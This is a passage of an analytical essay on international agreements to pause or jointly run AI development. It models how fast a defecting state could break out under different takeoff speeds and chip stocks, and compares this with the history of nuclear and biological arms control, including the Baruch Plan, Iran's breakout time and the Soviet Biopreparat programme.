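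All these dates assume that the members stop AI development at the beginning of the takeoff. If they stop at the halfway point instead, a full-speed programme could finish in about three months in an 18-month takeoff and about four in a 36-month one. Both are much shorter than the critical window, so an agreement between equals would fail from the start at either speed. The stopping point can therefore matter more than the length of the takeoff.

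Plan A's pause would come even later, at the end of Gan's takeoff. Gan does not model the last step, from there to superintelligence, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes as much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The formula also assumes that the defector can use all of its country's chips. If a covert project had 1% of them, it would begin with a tenth of the research capacity, and the three-month sprint from the halfway point would take it about 18 months. Good control of chips could therefore make up for a high limit or a fast takeoff, unless the project found a way to do without them.

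In Gan's main example, the rate of growth in computing power affects when support ends more than the length of the takeoff does. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, support ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Of the inputs he varies one at a time, only the cost of monitoring has as large an effect. Between equals with a decisive lead of 12 months, the same change would end support at about month 7.8 instead of 12.4, and slowing growth to one doubling a year would delay the end to about month 21.9. If AI helped design and build chips, a fast takeoff and rapid growth in computing power could occur together, so the members should not treat them as separate risks.

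### How long a decisive lead must be

Delaney argues that the United States would not gain supremacy by reaching any capability threshold a week before China. Supremacy depends on the size of the capability gap, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good. The current American lead, which the AI Futures Project estimates at four to eight months, has not let the United States dominate China.

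A lead of the same number of months could be a much larger advantage during a takeoff, so no fixed number of months can define a decisive lead. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a takeoff lasting years could give one project a decisive advantage, because technology would change more during each year of its lead. This fits the acceleration in Gan's model, where six months cover 10% of the distance at the beginning and 71% at the end.

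A defector must also turn its better AI into power over others, which may take much longer than training it. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a rival's nuclear forces. Governments can keep the systems that control these weapons disconnected from outside networks, and an attack that destroyed most of the weapons might still leave dozens to retaliate with. Weapons and factories also take time to build, and a faster takeoff in software would not speed up this work in proportion.

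Suppose that nine months of progress produced the necessary AI, but the defector needed another six months to turn it into dominance, during which the others could still stop it. By Gan's formula, an agreement between equals would then last until about month 44 instead of month 5.7. The extra six months make such a difference because, unlike the time needed for research, they do not shrink as computing power grows. But by then, the others probably could not stop the defector just by restarting their own research. They would need a response that worked against a more capable opponent, such as sabotage or nuclear deterrence.

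Delaney notes that a state with a large enough lead could also use it to interfere with its rivals' AI development. If this kept them from catching up, the defector would not need to win a war at once, and a lead that was initially too small to dominate anyone might become decisive.

Members of a joint project could try to slow the last stretch of development, when each month of lead matters most. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the delay to come late, because the danger is greatest then and AI can help most with safety research. One of its proposals would let companies use a model for AI research only once nine months have passed since it finished training. This rule has a larger effect in a fast takeoff, because a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest ones.

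However, a rival that ignores the rule benefits from the delay. In Gan's simulations of a leader that slows down while its rival races, such a delay raises the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. A ceiling on the risk the leader may take each month raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, so the rival can catch up at a high and dangerous level of capability. A rule that holds the leader's capability research to 5% of its computing power throughout, with 25% for safety, lowers the chance to 41% because it spreads the delay over the whole takeoff.

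A covert project would be much weaker than Gan's rival, which races openly with all its resources, but it creates the same kind of difficulty. The schedule that is safest if everyone complies also gives a cheater the most time to make progress when progress is most valuable.

### The dispute over stored computing power

The members of an agreement partly determine how fast a later takeoff would be by deciding how many chips the world builds in the meantime. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought criticises Plan A on these grounds. He compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder, because the parties hold back software progress while the deal lasts but could turn all those chips to AI research at once if it broke down.

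His calculation starts from an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much computing power makes the explosion in AI capability about five times as fast. He expects computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2033, so if the agreement collapsed that year, the explosion would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the agreement collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day.

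The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, gives a slightly different estimate. It says that cutting computing power to a tenth would slow the explosion by a factor of six, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and 8. The table extends these figures to larger changes and adds Gan's assumption that research grows with the square root of computing power.

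| Speed-up from ten times the chips | Year-long explosion with 100 times the chips | With 10,000 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (Gan's assumption) | 37 days | 4 days |
| 3.5 (low estimate) | 30 days | 2 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (central estimate) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (high estimate) | 6 days | 2 hours |

The most extreme figures are hard to believe, because they assume that more chips would shorten every step of the research. Training a model or running an experiment takes some time however many chips are available. If such steps made up a tenth of the original year, an explosion would still take about five weeks in 2040. Even that would be far too short for new negotiations, and probably too short to test each new system properly.

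The AI Futures Project accepts that international agreements create this danger, and says it proposed mutually assured chip destruction for that reason. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to carry this out. Each side could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or both sides could build their data centres in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada. An attack on such a site would kill nobody and be less likely to start a world war.

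Whichever method they chose, the parties would have to act faster than the intelligence explosion they feared. Five weeks would give leaders time to examine the evidence and still destroy the data centres. If they had only a few days, they would have to decide in advance what would trigger the destruction, and both sides could then lose most of their computing power to a false alarm.

The AI Futures Project argues that building fewer chips would make a small covert project, which can copy algorithms but not chips, more valuable. It nevertheless lists a version of the plan that limits chips instead as worth studying, and says that this version would be easier to enforce.

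Suppose a covert project needs a year to finish its sprint, and the others can make the same progress with declared chips once they discover it. On the central estimate, they need about two months if they have ten times as many chips as the project, and less than two days if they have a thousand times as many. A thousandfold advantage therefore lets them discover the project nearly two months later than a tenfold advantage would and still finish first.

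Further growth adds very little. Raising the advantage from a thousandfold to ten thousandfold would gain the others about a day and a half, but it would make any open race another six times as fast. The reply to Davidson therefore supports having many more chips than any covert project could hide, but only weakly supports letting the total grow without end. The group estimates that China could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's chips, so the declared stock would already be about 70 to 1,000 times as large as the hidden one when the deal began.

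## How nuclear and biological agreements handled breakout

Nobody has tested an AI monopoly, but since 1946 governments have tried to stop one another from breaking out of limits on nuclear and biological weapons. Their first attempt was a plan for an international monopoly.

### The atomic monopoly of 1946

Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written for a US government committee under Dean Acheson. It became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five-member group that wrote it.

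The five first considered letting each country run its own atomic industry under inspection, but decided this could not work. Peaceful and military work were almost identical for most of the way to a bomb. A single plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the science, and they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A country that doubted another's good faith would also have a strong reason to start secret work of its own.

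They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium supply, run every dangerous plant and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors. A national uranium mine or separation plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to show that it existed. Barnard and colleagues thought a secret effort running from the mine to the bomb would be too large to hide.

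That left the danger of seizure, since every plant had to stand in some country. The planners accepted that United Nations guards could be little more than a token against the host's army, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among the major powers. If one power seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The Authority would also keep stocks small and, where it could, mix them with material that made them unsuitable for bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* estimates that, after a seizure, there would be "a year or more" of warning before the country had enough weapons to have an important influence on a war.

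Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, while one that seized a plant might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. Peaceful plants would have shortened the time a defector needed to build a bomb, much as a joint AI project would shorten the time a defector needed to reach decisive capability. But Baruch presumed that nobody would start a war with only one bomb, so the other countries would still have had some time left after a defector built its first.

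Baruch also insisted on punishing violators. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto any penalty, and he wanted to remove the veto in atomic matters because there would be no time for a long debate between a violation and the response.

The Baruch Plan failed before any country could break out of it. The United States wanted international control in place before it gave up any bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in six months of debate. The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its veto, abstained in the vote at the end of December 1946. Soviet papers in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an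 agreement was possible or even desirable.

The transition gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*'s chapter on this period assured American readers that their country would have atomic plants on its soil throughout, and so would be in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed. Soviet readers could see that a collapse would leave their country with nothing. The follower in Gan's model is more tempted to defect for a similar reason. It expects less from an agreement that preserves the leader's advantage.

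The planners also overestimated how long the lead they were protecting would last. They reported a general view that the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the planners finished writing.

### Punishment after detection

Early arms control debates focused on how to catch violators. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (1961), the subject of Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001).

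Iklé thought a violator could hope to discourage, circumvent or absorb the response to its violation. People around the world would soon forget the violation. Economic sanctions would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more.

He divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, while punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. He thought restorative measures deterred poorly, because a violator would gain if nobody responded and lose nothing if somebody did.

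Sabotage that only restores an AI pause is also a weak deterrent, because a cheat loses little when caught. If it lost nothing at all, only certain detection would deter it. Iklé warned that punitive measures would also burden the countries imposing them, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

In a 1962 article on the role of deterrence in total disarmament, Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued that countries would need to deter one another even after destroying their weapons, because they would still know how to make more. Peace would depend on whether the first country to rearm could gain a decisive lead.

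Nearly half a century later, Schelling (2009) returned to the problem in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, pointing out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of his refrigerator. He expected responsible governments to hide some, if only because they would assume that others had. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when two countries have 1,000 each, but they give whoever hid them a monopoly once both countries have supposedly disarmed. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a secret stock of chips would be worth more in a world with few declared ones.

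Schelling feared that any serious crisis after disarmament would set off a race to rearm, and that the winner would use its first few weapons to destroy the others' facilities or demand their surrender. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disputes this, arguing that a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating armies and that powers that had agreed to disarm would presumably have accepted that limit. They would also have arranged a swift conventional response to any violation. The two sides disagree about how much advantage the first few weapons would give, and the corresponding uncertainty about AI is much greater.

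### Measuring breakout time in Iran

Schelling thought it was more useful to ask how many bombs a country could build, and by what date, than whether it "has the bomb". Negotiators put a version of this measure at the centre of the 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers. They defined breakout time as how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Turning the uranium into a working weapon would take additional time.

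Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Centrifuges raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units:

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

F, P and W are the kilograms of uranium that go in, come out as product and come out as waste. The lowercase letters are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Dividing the enrichment work required by the amount the centrifuges can do in a year gives the breakout time in years.

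The table applies this to a bomb containing 25 kg of uranium-235, assuming each of Iran's basic centrifuges does 0.9 units of work a year. The inputs are rounded.

| Starting material | Uranium-235 left in the waste | Work needed (units) | Centrifuges | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal: ample uranium at 3.67% | 0.7% | 1,460 | 10,000 | 2 months |
| Under the deal: a small stock at 3.67%, then natural uranium | 0.3% | 4,420 | 5,060 | 12 months |
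| After the deal: ample uranium at 60% | 20% | 62 | 5,060 | 5 days |

The first two rows match American officials' estimate that the deal lengthened the breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The deal limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of the basic type and 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67%. Iran shipped almost all of its stock of enriched uranium to Russia. By the same arithmetic, halving the number of centrifuges without removing the stock would have raised the breakout time to only about four months, and removing the stock without cutting centrifuges would have raised it to only about six. The stock mattered more because it represented enrichment work that Iran had already done.

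Such stored progress would be harder to deal with under a limit on AI, because no country can prove it has given up every copy of a trained model.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, partly because its limits would expire in stages, and restored American sanctions. International inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance at the time. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them openly rather than through a secret breakout. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior US defence official, told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018.

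The last row of the table explains the collapse. Enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes only about 1% of the work of reaching 90% from natural uranium, so even the 5,060 centrifuges that the deal allowed could finish in under a week. A member that has taken the earlier steps openly may therefore need to hide very little to complete the rest in secret.

Suppose inspectors would take a month on average to detect a rush to build a nuclear weapon. They would almost certainly detect it within 12 months, but would have only a 15% chance of detecting it within five days, before anyone had begun to respond.

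Yet Iran did not make the dash, though for more than two years it could have completed it within weeks. American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that it was not building a weapon. This counts against the idea that being close to a bomb is enough to trigger a breakout. A dash would have risked an attack by Israel or the United States, and a first bomb would not have let Iran dominate either of them. Being visibly close to a bomb may also have given Iran some of the benefits of having one, such as bargaining power, at less risk.

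Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined in, bombing Iran's enrichment sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear work, estimated that Iran held about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at the time, enough for about nine bombs on the assumptions in the table. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. UN sanctions returned in September, and in November the IAEA reported that its inspectors had still not been able to verify the stockpile.

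The threshold thus seems to have increased the temptation to strike more than the temptation to break out. The attack also damaged monitoring, so outsiders knew less about the most dangerous material than before.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was among the first to sign, and soon afterwards greatly expanded its secret programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

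In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation the following year. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that account plausible. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

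The convention had entered into force in 1975, so about 14 years passed before a major source revealed what was happening. If that were the average time to discovery, the chance of discovery in any given year would be about 7%. A single case cannot establish a rate, but this one shows that a large secret program can run for years before an insider exposes it. Tens of thousands of people either kept the secret or knew too little to give it away, in a closed society that punished disclosure severely.

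The convention made the secret easier to keep. It created no inspectorate, and a country that suspected another could only complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It also allows work on dangerous germs for defensive and other peaceful purposes, and Roberts calls the line between permitted and prohibited biological work murky. Barnard and colleagues had wanted to avoid this problem by making certain operations illegal regardless of motive. A ceiling on the computation used to train a model follows their principle, and it is clear what would violate it. A ban on research that leads towards superintelligence has more of the convention's ambiguity, because much of the same research would also improve permitted systems.

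This case offers little support for the claim that temptation grows as a decisive capability approaches. The Soviet Union cheated from the start, when no decisive weapon was near, and low odds of detection seem to explain its behaviour better. Suspicion also played a part. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he had long believed the Americans were running a similar programme. President Nixon had ended theirs in 1969, but the convention gave neither side a way to check.

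The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades without gaining dominance over any other country. The violation was enormous, but it had little strategic effect, so the other parties survived even though they discovered it late.

### North Korea's open withdrawal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the US negotiator, said sanctions played an important part in persuading the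 North Korean leaders.

That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it needed to give only one day because the rest of the notice period had already run in 1993.

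North Korea was close to a bomb when it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Inspectors had been watching about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several weapons, and North Korea could extract it within months. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, 45 months after the announcement.

North Korea left the treaty when it had little work left to build a bomb, which fits the argument that the incentive to defect grows as the remaining distance shrinks. But the other parties had plenty of warning, because they saw the inspectors leave and heard the withdrawal announced nearly four years before the test. The Security Council imposed no penalty for the withdrawal. It imposed its first sanctions over a nuclear test in October 2006, the same month as the test.

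This is the kind of failure Iklé warned about. North Korea could discourage a military response because its artillery could shell Seoul, and it could withstand economic pressure as long as China did not want it to collapse. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq. Governments disliked every available response, so having more time to respond would have made little difference.

Another obstacle, which Roberts noted before the withdrawal, is that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Roberts also observed that allies sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to help punish a violator. An AI breakout that threatened to give one country power over all the rest should produce a broader coalition. Smaller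 violations leading up to it might not, especially if they first threatened only the nearest rival.

### What carries over to AI

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses nuclear arms control as a case study for verifying AI agreements and finds plausible similarities. In both fields, inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, outwit well-funded opponents and track a country's entire stock of dual-use equipment. The most important difference Baker notes is that governments are probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, because AI security has been a fairly low priority. This could change as the dangers become more pressing. That willingness determines the critical window in Gan's model. The nuclear record suggests that a government's priorities may change too late, since Iran's rivals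 were willing to fight a war in 2025 after failing to preserve a much less burdensome agreement.

Nuclear inspectors also have something fixed to measure. Barnard and colleagues thought control was manageable because every route to a bomb began with uranium, and no foreseeable discovery would change that. They wrote that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could soon come from clay or iron. Chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium in AI, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed for a given result. The separative work needed for a bomb is the same today as in 1946, so negotiators could calculate a breakout time and argue only over the inputs. For AI, they would have to guess both how much work remains and how fast a hidden team could do it.

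Nuclear verification also relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently against objective standards, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. No comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in AI systems before it appears. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive. An accused government could therefore dispute evidence of a dangerous capability for as long as Soviet officials disputed the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

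Knowledge may also help a defector more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped country as much as one year out of five. That country would still have had to build mines, reactors and separation plants. In Gan's main example, most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's knowledge. That is an assumption, but a country with large declared data centres already has the AI equivalent of the plants.

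The 1946 idea of spreading the plants would still help protect a joint AI project from seizure. Suppose five members each host a fifth of the chips and one seizes its share. If research grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, the other four could do twice as much research as the defector by pooling their chips. With only two members, the two sides would be even. But every member would need a copy of the newest model, which would make the model easier to steal. The 1946 planners expected a year of warning because a state would need that long to build a stock of bombs, whereas a state that seized a data centre near the end of a takeoff might need only weeks to finish.

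The largest difference between nuclear and AI breakout is how much the defector could gain. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, and in that time it could not stop the Soviet Union from controlling Eastern Europe or building a bomb of its own. North Korea's first device did not let it dominate South Korea, which had a powerful ally. Because a first bomb was not decisive against armed rivals, other countries could fail to prevent a breakout and still contain its results by deterrence. Deterrence might also give some protection against an AI breakout, since a country with nuclear missiles could threaten a rival that had just built superintelligence. But an advanced AI, unlike a bomb, might speed up its own improvement and widen a lead that began as a few months. If it did, the members of an AI agreement could not count on having years to recover from a failure to prevent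 breakout, as the nuclear powers did.
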